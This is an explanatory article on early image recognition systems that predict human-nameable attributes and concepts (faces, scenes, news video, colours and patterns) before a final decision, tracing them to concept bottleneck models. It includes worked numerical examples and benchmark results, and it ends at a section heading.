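# Image recognition through human-nameable intermediate outputs before concept bottleneck models

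## Recognition in two steps: from pixels to named properties to a decision

In image recognition, a computer assigns a label to a picture, such as the species of a bird, the identity of a face or the kind of room. Most systems go from pixels to label without producing anything in between that a person could name. From about 2003 to 2019, some computer vision researchers built systems that first predicted properties with ordinary names, such as "striped", "wearing a hat" or "has a beak", and then used those predictions to recognise, search or explain images. Such a property is usually called an *attribute*. In *Visual Attributes*, a book that collects much of this work, Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017) require that people can understand an attribute and that a machine can detect it. Some systems used the names of whole objects or scenes as intermediate predictions, such as "contains a sailboat".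 Any set of named predictions between the pixels and the final decision is called a *semantic intermediate representation*.

The idea was later revived as the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM), a neural network that predicts human-specified concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named it in *Concept Bottleneck Models* and showed that a person can change the label by overwriting a predicted concept at test time. They called the idea "classic" and pointed to two systems from 2009, one for faces and one for animals, as earlier versions.

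### The standard pipeline of about 2008

Raw pixels are a poor input for a classifier because a small movement of the camera changes nearly all of them. So researchers first computed *low-level features*, which are measurements of colour, edges, gradients or texture made by fixed, hand-designed rules. Four of these features recur in the work of this period.

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) describes one small patch of the image by measuring how brightness changes in 8 directions over a 4-by-4 grid, which gives 128 numbers. HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) makes similar measurements in a regular grid of cells over a whole window, which captures an object's outline. GIST summarises an entire scene by measuring how much edge structure there is, at each direction and scale, in each part of a coarse grid. A bag of visual words summarises thousands of patches as one list of fixed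 length. A clustering algorithm groups patches from many training images, each group becomes a "word", and the list records how often each word occurs in the picture. The final vector of numbers that represents the image, whichever method produces it, is called its *descriptor*.

The descriptor then goes to a classifier, most often a *support vector machine* (SVM). Training a two-class SVM finds the flat boundary between the classes with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. For a new descriptor x, the SVM computes w·x + b, where w holds one learned weight per entry and b is a constant. The sign of the result gives the class, and its size is a rough measure of confidence. A function called a kernel allows curved boundaries. For more than two classes, researchers usually trained one SVM per class against all the rest and chose the class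 with the highest score.

Csurka, Dance and colleagues set out the bag-of-words version of this pipeline in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, and by 2007 most entries in the field's main public competition were variations on it. They tested it on 1,776 photographs of faces, buildings, trees, cars, phones, bikes and books. With a vocabulary of 1,000 visual words and a simple probabilistic classifier in place of the SVM, the system labelled 80 per cent of the trees correctly but only 44 per cent of the buildings, and it mislabelled 19 per cent of the buildings as books. These errors are hard to explain because the evidence behind each decision is a thousand counts of visual words. Csurka and colleagues acknowledged that a visual word need not correspond to anything like an eye or a car wheel, as they had chosen the vocabulary solely for how well it classified. Nobody could look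 at the counts for a mislabelled building and identify which one was wrong.

### A layer of names in between

Parikh and Grauman (2011) describe the traditional approach as one that maps low-level features directly to category labels. The two-step alternative breaks that mapping in the middle. In the notation of Koh and colleagues:

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the image. The attribute step, g, turns it into k numbers, one for each named property, and the decision step, f, turns those numbers into the decision y.

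In 2008 the attribute step reused the old pipeline. To build a classifier for an attribute such as eyeglasses, a researcher collected pictures with and without them, computed low-level features, and trained an SVM to tell the two groups apart. Repeating this for k attributes gave k classifiers, whose scores together made up g(x). Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) wrote out the whole chain in *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*. Their system computes low-level features F(I) from a face image I and passes them through trait classifiers to get a list of scores C(I), which a final classifier D uses to make the decision. Since the task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person, D compares two lists: v = D(C(I₁), C(I₂)), where a positive v means the same person.

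In *Describing Objects by their Attributes* (2009), Farhadi, Endres and colleagues built the same kind of chain for everyday objects. They represented each object with 9,751 numbers computed from colour, texture, edges and HOG-based visual words. They used these numbers to train classifiers for 64 attributes of shape, part and material ("is 3D boxy", "has wheel", "is furry"), then trained category models on the outputs of those classifiers.

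Koh and colleagues distinguish named properties from hand-designed features. In traditional feature engineering, a person writes the rule that computes the feature, whereas with named properties the person supplies the name and some labelled examples, and a learning algorithm finds the rule. This makes it possible to use properties like "furry", since nobody knows how to write a formula for fur. However, the rule the algorithm finds may not match the name.

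### A worked example with two birds

Grauman's lecture slides, *Attributes* (2016), use the American goldfinch and the indigo bunting to make the point that few people can name the species, but almost anyone can say whether the belly is yellow. A hypothetical system might know only these two birds and three attributes (yellow belly, black wings and cone-shaped beak). The numbers below are invented. The attribute step gives each attribute a score between 0 and 1. The decision step is linear: it multiplies each score by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 2. It chooses goldfinch if the total is above zero and bunting if it is below.

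The photograph shows a goldfinch against the light, so its belly comes out dark and the yellow-belly classifier gives only 0.2. A birdwatcher sees the mistake and overwrites that one score with 1.

| Attribute | Weight | Predicted score | Adds to total | Score after correction | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow belly | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Black wings | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
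| Cone-shaped beak | 0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Constant | | | −2.0 | | −2.0 |
| **Total** | | | **−0.4** | | **2.0** |
| **Decision** | | | **Indigo bunting** | | **American goldfinch** |

An *intervention* replaces a predicted value with a corrected one, so that the decision changes accordingly. The table also shows what would have happened with different scores. With the other scores unchanged, any yellow-belly score above one third would have made the answer goldfinch. The beak score could not have affected the answer, because both species have cone-shaped beaks and its weight is therefore zero. The same beak classifier would be useful in a system that also had to recognise ducks.

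The intervention changes only a number inside the model, not the bird itself. Koh and colleagues note that a property need not cause the label for a correction to help, as long as it predicts the label. Whether a correction helps also depends on the decision step. If the training data had led to a weight of 0.1 for the yellow belly, the birdwatcher would have corrected the score and still got the wrong species.

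### Four uses of named properties

The arithmetic above depends on how the system's parts are connected, and many systems with attributes connect them differently. A system described as "using attributes" may therefore not let a person correct them. There are four arrangements to distinguish.

In a strict *bottleneck*, the decision is exactly y = f(g(x)), so the image can affect it only through the named properties. If a person sets all k values, the decision is f applied to those values, and the photograph no longer has any influence. If the person sets only one value, the other predictions stay the same and the decision changes by exactly the amount f assigns to that property. The attribute version of the face verifier by Kumar and colleagues has this form because D takes only the trait scores as input.

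Other systems use attributes as extra features beside the raw ones, so that y = f(x, g(x)). This often makes sense for accuracy, since the raw features can supply information the attributes leave out. But it also lets the raw features affect the decision without passing through the named attributes. Suppose the bird classifier also receives the low-level features, and for this photograph they add −2.5 to the total, largely because the pixels around the belly are dark. After the birdwatcher's correction, the total is 2.0 − 2.5 = −0.5, and the answer is still indigo bunting. The correction changed the named estimate of belly colour, but the raw features contain a second, unnamed estimate that still affects the total. Koh and colleagues give this as the reason people cannot intervene cleanly on a single concept in such a model.

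Attributes can also serve as an *auxiliary training target*. One network learns to predict both the attributes and the final label from the same internal features, in the hope that learning about beaks and bellies will make those features better for telling species apart. Feris and colleagues report that predicting facial attributes in this way helped systems detect and align faces. At test time, though, the network does not use its attribute predictions to choose the label, so changing the yellow-belly score to 1 changes the list of attributes but not the predicted species. In a closely related approach, which machine learning researchers call privileged information, attribute labels are available during training but are not used afterwards.

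Finally, the attributes may be the output itself. Farhadi and colleagues proposed to shift the goal of recognition "from naming to describing". Their system could report that an animal outside its list of categories was furry and had four legs. It could also report what was odd about a familiar animal, such as a bird with no visible head. A person can correct such a description, but no later decision depends on it.

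So corrected properties determine the decision only in the strict bottleneck, which loses any relevant information that isn't in the list of named properties.

### Why researchers took the detour

Going through named properties costs labelling effort and risks throwing information away. Researchers gave four main reasons for doing it anyway.

One benefit of named properties was that classes could share them. Cars, buses and motorbikes all have wheels, so pictures of each can help to train one wheel classifier, which can then be used for a new kind of vehicle without further training. This matters most for rare things. Feris and colleagues note that ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, had 30 categories of mushroom with 1,000 images each, while nature has more than ten thousand species. Farhadi and colleagues found that attributes helped most with naming objects when training examples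 were few, which they attributed to sharing and to the compactness of the representation. *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer* (Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling, 2009) took sharing to the extreme case of classes that the system knew only from a list of attributes.

Compactness was a separate reason to describe images by attributes. Kumar and colleagues' system reduced a face to 65 attribute scores, and short vectors take little memory to store and little computation to compare. Grauman notes that k yes-or-no attributes can in principle distinguish 2ᵏ categories, so 8 would be enough for 200 species of bird.

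That count is an upper limit, and practice fell far short of it. Farhadi and colleagues had 64 attributes and just 20 object categories. Even when they gave a classifier attributes labelled by people, which removed any vision errors, it picked the right category only 74 per cent of the time. A cat and a dog, for example, can have the same value for every attribute on the list. To separate such categories, they added 1,000 "discriminative attributes", which are learned splits such as "cats have it and dogs don't" that have no other name. Kumar and colleagues met the same limit with faces. They remarked that many cues to identity can't be described concisely, and they added classifiers for how much a nose or a mouth resembles that of a reference person. So by 2009 both teams were already using more than plainly describable properties. This also limits correction, because in a system with 64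 named scores and 1,000 unnamed ones, a user who fixes "has beak" still can't check the unnamed scores.

Searching by words was a more practical motive. Image search by low-level features finds pictures with similar colours and textures, and Csurka and colleagues observed that such descriptions often have little to do with what the picture shows. Someone looking for a person with a moustache and glasses can describe them in words but has no example image. A witness to a crime is in the same position, which is why Feris and colleagues mention police work among the applications. If a system has already scored every picture in a collection for "moustache" and "glasses", it can rank the pictures by those two scores, and the user can narrow the query by adding a word.

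The remaining motive was two-way communication with users more generally. A system can explain a decision by listing the properties behind it. A person can teach it a new category by description, give feedback on search results ("less formal than these"), or answer questions about a picture that is hard for the system. Grauman organises her whole lecture around such exchanges. All of them depend on the system applying words as the person does, and even people do not fully agree with each other. When Farhadi and colleagues compared attribute labels for the same objects, they agreed with one another on 84.3 per cent, and the paid online workers who did most of the labelling agreed with one another on 84.1 per cent.

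## Scene and video concepts as image features, up to 2007

The 2009 systems for faces and everyday objects had predecessors in image and video search. From about 2003, researchers there trained detectors for named things, mostly materials, objects, places or events ("water", "airport", "handshaking"). They used the detectors' outputs as features, more often for search than for classification.

### The semantic gap

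Most image search systems of the 1990s worked by example. The user supplied a picture, and the system computed its low-level features and returned the pictures with the closest features. This works for someone who already has a photograph of an object and wants to find the same object under slightly different conditions. It works badly for most other purposes, because users expect results that are similar in meaning. *Concept-Based Video Retrieval*, a survey of the field by Snoek and Worring (2009), calls this problem the *semantic gap*, meaning that the features a machine extracts do not correspond to the interpretation a person gives to the same data. For example, whether a picture contains a windmill is objective, but windmills vary so much in model, shape and colour that a rule about pixels is unlikely to cover them.

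Some researchers had written detection rules by hand, one concept at a time, for sunsets, news anchors and indoor scenes, but there were far too many concepts to cover this way. The alternative was to learn every detector from labelled examples, using the same features and algorithm for all of them. Such a system could give every picture a list of concept scores, and researchers began to use that list as a descriptor.

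### Landscapes as proportions of water, rock and foliage

Vogel and Schiele (2004), in *Natural Scene Retrieval Based on a Semantic Modeling Step*, applied the idea to landscape photographs. They used a classifier to label each local region of an image with a named material, such as grass, rocks or foliage. A "concept-occurrence vector" then recorded the share of regions given each label. Suppose a photograph has 100 regions, and the classifier labels 50 of them water, 30 foliage and 20 rocks. The vector is then 0.5 for water, 0.3 for foliage, 0.2 for rocks and zero for every other material. It stays the same whether the water is blue or grey, provided the classifier recognises both as water.

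The second step used these vectors to retrieve images from six categories: coasts, rivers and lakes, forests, plains, mountains, and sky and clouds. Vogel and Schiele found that retrieval using the named materials gave better results than retrieval using low-level features computed directly on the image.

Their descriptor resembles a bag of visual words, except that each word has a meaning. If a lake scene is misclassified as plains, a person can look for regions of water that the classifier labeled as grass.

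Landscapes often fall between categories, as when a lake lies below a mountain, so Vogel and Schiele (2007) also ranked scenes by how close they were to a category. They used rankings collected from people to learn a distance between concept vectors, and the resulting automatic rankings correlated highly with the human ones. The human rankings changed only how the second step compared the vectors, not the concept names.

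### Model vectors and the concepts of television news

Video researchers had a larger vocabulary of concepts. They also had a shared competition, TRECVID, supported by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in which research groups searched the same footage for named concepts. Its concept detection task ran from 2002 to 2009 and a successor ran from 2010 to 2015, according to *TRECVid Semantic Indexing of Video* (Awad, Snoek and colleagues, 2016). The usual unit was the shot, a continuous stretch of camera footage, which systems often represented by a single still called the key frame.

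In 2003 John Smith, Milind Naphade and Apostol Natsev of IBM proposed describing a video shot by its scores from a whole set of concept detectors, rather than using each detector only to find its own concept. Their *model vector* lists these scores, each of which depends on how far the shot lies from the boundary of an SVM trained for that concept. Users can then search by example, with model vectors compared in place of colour histograms. A shot of an aircraft on a runway might score high on "airplane" and "outdoors" and low on "face", and so match similar shots even if there is no detector for runways. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rasiwasia, Moreno and Vasconcelos (2007) credit this work as the first to learn a separate model for each concept and then search by example in the space of their scores.

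In *Semantic Representation, Search and Mining of Multimedia Content*, Natsev, Naphade and Smith of IBM extended model vectors from search to classification and clustering. They also used them to add new concepts. A user labelled example shots, the existing detectors scored them, and a new classifier learned to recognise the concept from those scores alone. This strict bottleneck, y = f(g(x)), preceded the face and animal systems by several years. High scores from poor detectors were unreliable, so a later version of the search method weighted each score by a measure of its detector's validity.

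All this depended on having a good list of concepts. The most ambitious attempt to make one was the Large-Scale Concept Ontology for Multimedia (LSCOM), which the US government funded. *LSCOM Lexicon Definitions and Annotations* (Kennedy, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2006) describes how intelligence analysts, ontology specialists and multimedia researchers chose the concepts. They judged whether each candidate would be useful, whether a person could observe it, and whether a machine could plausibly detect it. They initially selected 834 concepts, and the first release had labels for 449 of them. Students at Columbia and Carnegie Mellon universities marked each concept present or absent in the key frames of 61,901 pieces of news video, making about 28 million judgements. Later researchers based general image descriptors on LSCOM's category list.

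LSCOM-Lite, a smaller set of 39 concepts, drew on 26,377 nouns from the BBC's search logs of late 1998. What people had searched for is a better basis for choosing which detectors to build than a researcher's guess.

The definitions in the full list vary widely in how much they depend on what is visible. "Handshaking" excludes hugging and holding hands, "people crying" requires visible tears, and "hospital" has separate entries for the outside and inside of the building. But a "congressman" is any sitting member of the House or Senate, which nobody can tell from a face. A detector trained on the congressman labels can only learn how members of Congress usually look on television, or what usually surrounds them.

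### How many detectors would be enough?

A few hundred concepts cover little of what people might search for in the news. Lin and Hauptmann, in *Which Thousand Words Are Worth a Picture?*, used an archive with more than a thousand annotated concepts to study which kinds were worth indexing. Hauptmann, Yan and Lin (2007), in *How many high-level concepts will fill the semantic gap in news video*, then estimated how many concepts a search engine would need and how accurate the detectors would have to be. Building thousands of detectors was impractical, so they simulated them, starting from human labels for 300 LSCOM concepts on TRECVID video.

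The accuracy measure here is *mean average precision* (MAP). Precision at a given rank is the fraction of results down to that rank that are correct, and the average precision of a ranked list is the mean of the precisions at each correct item. If a query's two correct shots appear at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. MAP is the mean of average precision over many queries, or over many concepts when it measures detectors. A list with a correct shot only at every tenth rank scores 0.10.

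Aly, Hiemstra and colleagues (2011), in *Simulating the future of concept-based video retrieval under improved detector performance*, set out the earlier team's procedure before criticising it. The simulated search engine ranked each shot d for a query q by a weighted sum:

score_q(d) = Σᵢ wᵢ fᵢ(d)

Here fᵢ(d) is 1 if concept i is present in the shot and −1 if it is absent, and wᵢ is the weight of that concept for the query. Hauptmann and colleagues found the weights that gave the highest average precision for each query. They simulated imperfect detectors by flipping labels at random until the error reached a chosen level. Since a real search engine would not know the best weights, they assumed it would achieve half the performance.

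Hauptmann and colleagues extrapolated from these simulations to larger vocabularies and concluded that fewer than 5,000 concepts, with detectors of only 0.10 MAP, would probably make searching broadcast news about as accurate as searching text on the web. The idea is that each weak detector adds a little evidence, and when enough of them are combined, their random errors largely cancel.

The assumption that errors cancel is the weakest part of the argument. Detectors trained on the same low-level features can all be wrong about the same shot, and adding more of them doesn't average out that error. The factor of one half is also an assumption, and going from 300 concepts to 5,000 is a large extrapolation. Aly and colleagues objected that real search engines use confidence scores, which can be informative even when a detector never classifies a shot as positive. For example, the scores may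 show that a few shots are more likely than the rest to contain a US flag, which helps a search for President Obama. They also objected that real detectors differ widely in quality, while the simulation gave them all the same level of error.

Aly and colleagues simulated detectors by drawing confidence scores from two bell curves, one for shots with the concept and one for shots without it. With about 100 concepts, the detectors needed a MAP of at least 0.60 to reach a search MAP of 0.20, which they took as sufficient for real use. This is compatible with the earlier estimate, which assumed five thousand poor detectors rather than a hundred good ones. But with the vocabularies available in 2007, detectors needed a MAP much higher than 0.10. The simulation also made simplifications, such as treating scores as independent and using the same two curves for every concept.

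A longer study by Hauptmann, Yan and colleagues (2007), *Can High-Level Concepts Fill the Semantic Gap in Video Retrieval?*, found that users could not predict which concepts would help their query. Someone looking for the president, for example, may not think to ask for flags. Understandable names therefore did not by themselves give users control over the search, and the system still needed a way to choose concepts for them.

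### An image as 371 probabilities

These results did not settle whether the names themselves helped. Smith's group had found that model vectors beat ordinary search by example, but Rasiwasia and colleagues pointed out that the two systems used different low-level features. The model vectors used many kinds of colour and texture measurements, while the ordinary search matched only colour or edge histograms, so the better features could have accounted for the whole gain.

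Rasiwasia and colleagues therefore built both kinds of search from the same features. They used 4,500 stock photographs, each with one to five keywords from a vocabulary of 371. For each keyword, they pooled the photographs that carried it and fitted a mixture of bell curves to measurements of small image patches. A new image then receives a probability for each of the 371 concepts, and these probabilities sum to 1. They called the result a *semantic multinomial*. The second step compares the query's probabilities p with those of a stored image, q, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

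KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero when the two lists are identical, and it grows when concepts that are probable for the query are improbable for the stored image. The system returns the images with the smallest divergences.

On 500 held-out query photographs, the semantic search reached a MAP of 0.1665, compared with 0.1094 for the purely visual search and 0.02 for chance. A result counted as correct if it came from the same themed disc of photographs as the query. Averaging the probabilities of several query images raised the semantic score by a further 29.8 per cent, while extra images did not improve the visual search. In one query, the system gave a photograph of a locomotive high probabilities for "train" and "railroad", but also for "bridge" and "arch", because the curve of the roof looked like an arch. Averaging could help in such cases because photographs of other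 trains from other angles would not lead to the same mistake.

The 371 names were also useful for subjects not among them. A picture of a smoking train can match pictures of factory chimneys through "smoke", although the vocabulary has no word for pollution. On 1,800 Flickr photographs in 18 classes outside the training themes, the semantic search was only marginally better with a single query image. When each method used its best number of query images, the semantic search's MAP was 55 per cent higher.

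In a final control, Rasiwasia and colleagues replaced the concepts with random groups of photographs and trained the models as before. Performance fell well below that of the visual search, and they concluded that the gain came from the semantic nature of the representation. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that not just any 371 groups would work. The photographs in a random group have no common content, so a model trained on them describes an average photograph and gives little information about any particular one. The control did not test whether groups of similar-looking pictures that nobody had named would have worked as well as named concepts such as "sky" and "train". That comparison became important once networks began to learn their own features.

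The semantic multinomial is also awkward to correct by hand. Its probabilities must sum to 1, so lowering the probability of "arch" means raising at least one other. In the bird example, a person could change the belly score without changing the beak score.

### From things to properties

Nearly all these vocabularies consisted of things a picture might contain. In *Learning Visual Attributes* (2007), Ferrari and Zisserman instead trained models of qualities that very different things can share: four colours (red, green, blue and yellow) and three patterns (stripes, dots and checkerboard).

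Their method first divides an image into segments of uniform colour or texture. It identifies colours from single segments and patterns from pairs of segments. Stripes are long, fairly straight segments that lie side by side, nearly parallel and similar in area. Their two colours can be anything but must stay the same across the pattern within one image, so the model covers both a zebra and a blue-and-white shirt. The model learned to represent dots as small, rounded segments inside a much larger one. The learning algorithm selected which measurements mattered for each attribute.

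The training pictures came mostly from Google image searches for the attribute's name, and many were wrong. For the colours, between 21 and 36 per cent of the 14 pictures per search had nothing to do with the colour, and 20 per cent of the 74 pictures for stripes had no stripes. There was a subtler difficulty as well. Most of the area in the pictures for "red" was white, because objects often stood on a white background, so a model that merely fitted those pictures would have learned white. Ferrari and Zisserman instead chose the model M that maximised a ratio:

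p(I₊ | M) / p(I₋ | M)

The numerator is the probability of the pictures for "red" under the model, and the denominator is the probability of the pictures for other colours. White is common in both sets, so it does not raise the ratio. This remedy works only when the negative pictures also contain the distraction. If the other colours had appeared on black backgrounds, white would have distinguished the pictures for "red" from the rest very well.

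On new photographs, the red and yellow models were right more than 90 per cent of the time when set so that false positives and false negatives were equally common. Stripes and dots were harder because the model had to recognise them from shape and layout alone. Removing the layout measurements substantially worsened the results for stripes. The system also marked which part of the image was striped or red, although its training labels applied only to whole images.

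Unlike the scene and video systems, Ferrari and Zisserman's system did not use its outputs in a second step. They suggested that a search engine could use attributes to find a spotted skirt, and that stripes learned from zebras could help with striped shirts, but their experiments covered only detecting the attribute and locating it in the image.

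## Face search and face verification by describable attributes, 2008–2011

Ferrari and Zisserman had suggested that attributes could help a search engine find a spotted skirt. *FaceTracer* (Kumar, Belhumeur and Nayar, 2008) described a search engine of this kind for faces. A user could type "smiling asian men with glasses" and search 3.1 million faces that the team had collected from the internet. Ordinary image search relied on text attached to the picture, which is often missing or wrong. Columbia University's project page gives the example of Flickr users who put the same tag on a whole set of photographs. Instead of text, FaceTracer used the outputs of ten attribute classifiers: gender, age, race, hair colour, eyewear, moustache, smiling, blurriness, lighting, and indoor or outdoor setting.

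### Training the face classifiers

Faces suit this approach because they all have the same layout. A commercial face detector found the corners of the eyes and mouth, and the system shifted, rotated and stretched each face to put those points in standard positions. It kept only faces looking within 10 degrees of straight ahead. After that, the mouth was always in one fixed region of the picture and the hair in another.

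Kumar and colleagues defined ten such regions. The system could extract colours, brightness or edges from each one, correct them for lighting in different ways, and keep every value, make a histogram, or record only the mean and variance. That gave 450 combinations, and different attributes needed different ones. To choose among them, they trained a small SVM on each combination and ran AdaBoost, an algorithm that picks classifiers one at a time and gives more weight to the examples that earlier picks got wrong. They then trained a single larger SVM on the features used by the top two to six picks. For hair colour, the top pick was the mean and variance of the colours in the hair region.

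The selection step mattered most for attributes that depend on a small part of the face. For smiling, an SVM trained on the pixels of the whole face had an error rate of 13.54 per cent, and the new method reduced it to 4.60 per cent. For gender, which affects the whole face, the error rate fell only from 9.52 to 8.62 per cent.

The training set contained 17,454 labels from many people. Error rates ranged from 1.61 per cent for lighting to 16.65 per cent for age, which the team attributed to labellers disagreeing about the age groups. The indoor-outdoor classifier was wrong 12.15 per cent of the time, although it received only the cropped face. All five of its features were colour values, so it presumably relied on the light falling on the skin. The team considered this a useful extra. It is also an early case of a classifier detecting something correlated with its label, since a face indoors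 beside a large window may have outdoor light on it.

### Answering "young blonde women"

FaceTracer scored every face in advance. It translated the words of each query into attributes using a dictionary, which mapped "young" to the youth age group, "blonde" to blond hair and "women" to female. It then converted each classifier's confidence into a probability, multiplied the probabilities and showed the faces with the highest products first.

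An invented example shows why it did not simply add the confidences. Suppose face A scores 1 for young, 1 for blond and 1 for female, while face B scores 1, 4 and −0.5. Adding the scores gives 3 for A and 4.5 for B, so a very blond person classified as male would rank first. A standard S-shaped function converts scores of −0.5, 1 and 4 into probabilities of about 0.38, 0.73 and 0.98. Multiplying each face's probabilities gives 0.39 for A and 0.27 for B, so A ranks first.

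Multiplying the scores also means that one mistaken low score can push a face far down the results, even if the face matches the query in every other respect. It is hard to say how often this happened, because the team showed example queries but did not measure how many of the right faces the search found.

Kumar writes in his doctoral thesis, *Describable Visual Attributes for Face Images*, that one advantage of attributes is that they can be combined into descriptions of any specificity. The FaceTracer team noted that in a personal photo collection with few people, a simple query could often find a particular person without face recognition. With enough attributes, the same method might tell strangers apart.

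### Sixty-five attributes for verification

In 2009, Kumar and colleagues applied describable attributes to face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. They had noticed that existing algorithms made seemingly avoidable mistakes, such as confusing men with women or young people with old. These algorithms could also fail to match two pictures of the same person when the pose or lighting changed slightly. Attribute scores should help with both problems, since they describe traits such as gender and nose shape, which stay the same when the lighting changes.

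The new system kept FaceTracer's features but slightly enlarged the regions to handle faces that were not looking straight ahead. While FaceTracer had trained its small SVMs once, before AdaBoost began choosing among them, the 2009 system built a set of up to six features for each attribute, at each step adding the feature that reduced the error most. This greedy search never reconsidered an earlier choice, but it did measure what each feature added to those already selected. An SVM with a curved boundary then learned the attribute from the selected features.

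Each of the 65 attributes needed at least 500 positive and 500 negative examples. The team hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and asked them to mark the faces that had a given attribute. Three workers saw each set of 30 faces, and the team kept a label only if all three agreed. In a month, the team collected 6.5 million responses and got over 125,000 confirmed labels from them, for less than $5,000.

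The unanimity rule removed careless answers but probably also removed borderline faces, such as those with slightly wavy hair. If the test faces went through the same filter, the published accuracies apply to fairly clear cases. Even so, accuracy ranged from 64.49 per cent for wavy hair to 95.50 per cent for colour photographs. Seventeen classifiers exceeded 90 per cent, and ten were below 75 per cent, including those for round jaw, oval face and curly hair.

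The three most accurate classifiers detected colour photographs, frowning and smiling, which are of little use for identifying someone. Face shape is much more useful, but the classifiers for it were among the least accurate. The system therefore had to combine many weak clues, so the team wanted as many attributes as possible.

### Comparing two faces

For each attribute i, let aᵢ be the score of one photograph and bᵢ the score of the other, both between −1 and 1. The system turns them into a pair of numbers:

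pᵢ = (|aᵢ − bᵢ|, aᵢbᵢ) · g(½(aᵢ + bᵢ))

The difference |aᵢ − bᵢ| is small when the scores agree. The product aᵢbᵢ is positive when both scores fall on the same side of the classifier's boundary and negative when they fall on opposite sides. The function g is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives more weight to pairs of scores whose average is near zero. Kumar and colleagues included it because an SVM learns to separate examples at its boundary, so they expected a difference between scores near the boundary to mean more than the same difference between two large scores.

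Here is the calculation for three attributes in two photographs, with invented scores:

| Attribute | Score a | Score b | Difference | Product | Weight g | Weighted pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.312 | (0.062, 0.150) |
| Moustache | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.01 | 0.399 | (0.080, −0.004) |
| Flash lighting | −0.7 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.63 | 0.397 | (0.635, −0.250) |

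The scores for "male" and "moustache" both differ by 0.2, but the moustache difference is given more weight because it crosses the boundary. The flash scores differ most, although the flash has nothing to do with identity. A final SVM, D, takes all 65 pairs as a list of 130 numbers and can learn from training pairs to give the flash little weight. In the team's own example, two photographs of the actress Halle Berry, the scores for flash and shiny skin differed greatly while the others were similar.

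The bell curve has a limited effect because the average of two scores is always between −1 and 1, and g falls only from 0.40 to 0.24 as the average moves from 0 to either extreme. Scores of −0.9 and 0.9 also average zero, so an extreme disagreement gets the full weight. The team found that removing the curve, or using only the difference or only the product, changed accuracy by no more than 1 per cent. In *Exploiting Relationship between Attributes for Improved Face Verification*, Song, Tan and Chen put the benefit of the product at about 2 per cent, but left it out of their system because it doubles the number of inputs.

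The formula describes a strict bottleneck, but in the experiments D received six additional numbers: three head angles, the detector's confidence in them, and two measures of image quality. These improved accuracy slightly.

Correcting a score by hand would be harder here than in the bird example, because someone who can see a moustache knows that its score should be positive but not whether it should be 0.2 or 0.9. When Columbia University later published attribute scores for a large set of faces, it warned users not to compare the sizes of the scores, even for the same attribute, because they are only distances from a classifier's boundary. The effect of changing one score also depends on all the others, because D has a curved boundary.

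### Similes

Kumar and colleagues used *simile classifiers* for cues that are hard to put into words. These classifiers compare parts of a face with those of reference people, so a face might be described as having a mouth like Barack Obama's and a nose like Owen Wilson's.

The team chose 60 reference people and eight regions of the face. For one person's mouth, for example, they trained an SVM to distinguish up to 600 pictures of that mouth from up to ten times as many pictures of other people's mouths. They trained a separate classifier for each combination of person, region and feature type. With six feature types, that made 60 × 8 × 6 = 2,880 classifiers.

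No one had to label these mouths, because training required only the identity of the person in each picture. That saved money and removed the need for a vocabulary, but it also made the scores harder to understand. Similes have labels but low nameability, because "a mouth like person 12's" refers to six different classifiers, one for each type of feature, and a user cannot tell which aspect of the mouth any of them responds to.

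The pictures of reference people came from PubFig, a collection the team built from internet searches for public figures. Its later version contains 58,797 images of 200 people, according to Columbia University. The 60 reference people form a development set and the other 140 are for testing, so that no system trains on the people it must tell apart.

### Results on Labeled Faces in the Wild

The main test used the benchmark from *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (Huang, Mattar and colleagues, 2008), which contains 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, taken from news articles. Most earlier face collections were photographed in studios or a few offices, where researchers controlled the pose and lighting. The news photographs vary much more in both, though few are side views or very dark.

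A system must decide whether the two photographs in each of 6,000 pairs show the same person, which about half do. The pairs are split into ten groups. The system trains on nine and is tested on the tenth, with each group serving once as the test set. No one in the test pairs appears in the training pairs, so the system cannot succeed by memorising faces. Guessing would get about 50 per cent right.

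Kumar and colleagues also gave the same pairs to people on Mechanical Turk and averaged ten answers for each pair. They repeated the test twice, once with everything but the face blacked out and once with only the face blacked out.

| Who judged the pairs | What they used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer | 65 attributes | 83.62% |
| Computer | Similes | 84.14% |
| Computer | Attributes and similes | 85.29% |
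| People | Whole photograph | 99.20% |
| People | Face only | 97.53% |
| People | Everything except the face | 94.27% |

The combined system reached 85.29 per cent accuracy and made 31.68 per cent fewer errors than the previous best, which implies that the earlier system was about 78.5 per cent accurate. *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, a survey by the benchmark's curators, Learned-Miller, Huang and colleagues, lowers the 85.29 per cent to 84.52 because the team had miscalculated accuracy. The corrected figure is still a large improvement on the earlier system. Systems with learned features later came close to 100 per cent.

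People who could not see the face at all did better than any of the computer systems. They could compare clothes and rooms, which may match in two pictures of the same person because news photographers often take several pictures of someone at one event. A computer could do the same, and would then do well on the benchmark without being any better at recognising faces. To prevent this, the team masked the background and used only features from the face.

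Even with the mask, two pictures from one event often have the same light on the face, and the 65 attributes include flash, harsh lighting, soft lighting and indoor or outdoor setting. These attributes may account for some of the system's accuracy, but the team did not test the system without them. PubFig draws on more varied sources and should be less affected. Columbia University lists the system's accuracy on PubFig as 78.65 per cent, about five points lower, but other differences between the two collections could also explain the gap.

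The human scores are not quite a fair target. Learned-Miller and colleagues point out that many of the people in the photographs are celebrities, whom the workers had probably seen before, while the rules forbid training a system on people in the test.

### Did the unnamed features win?

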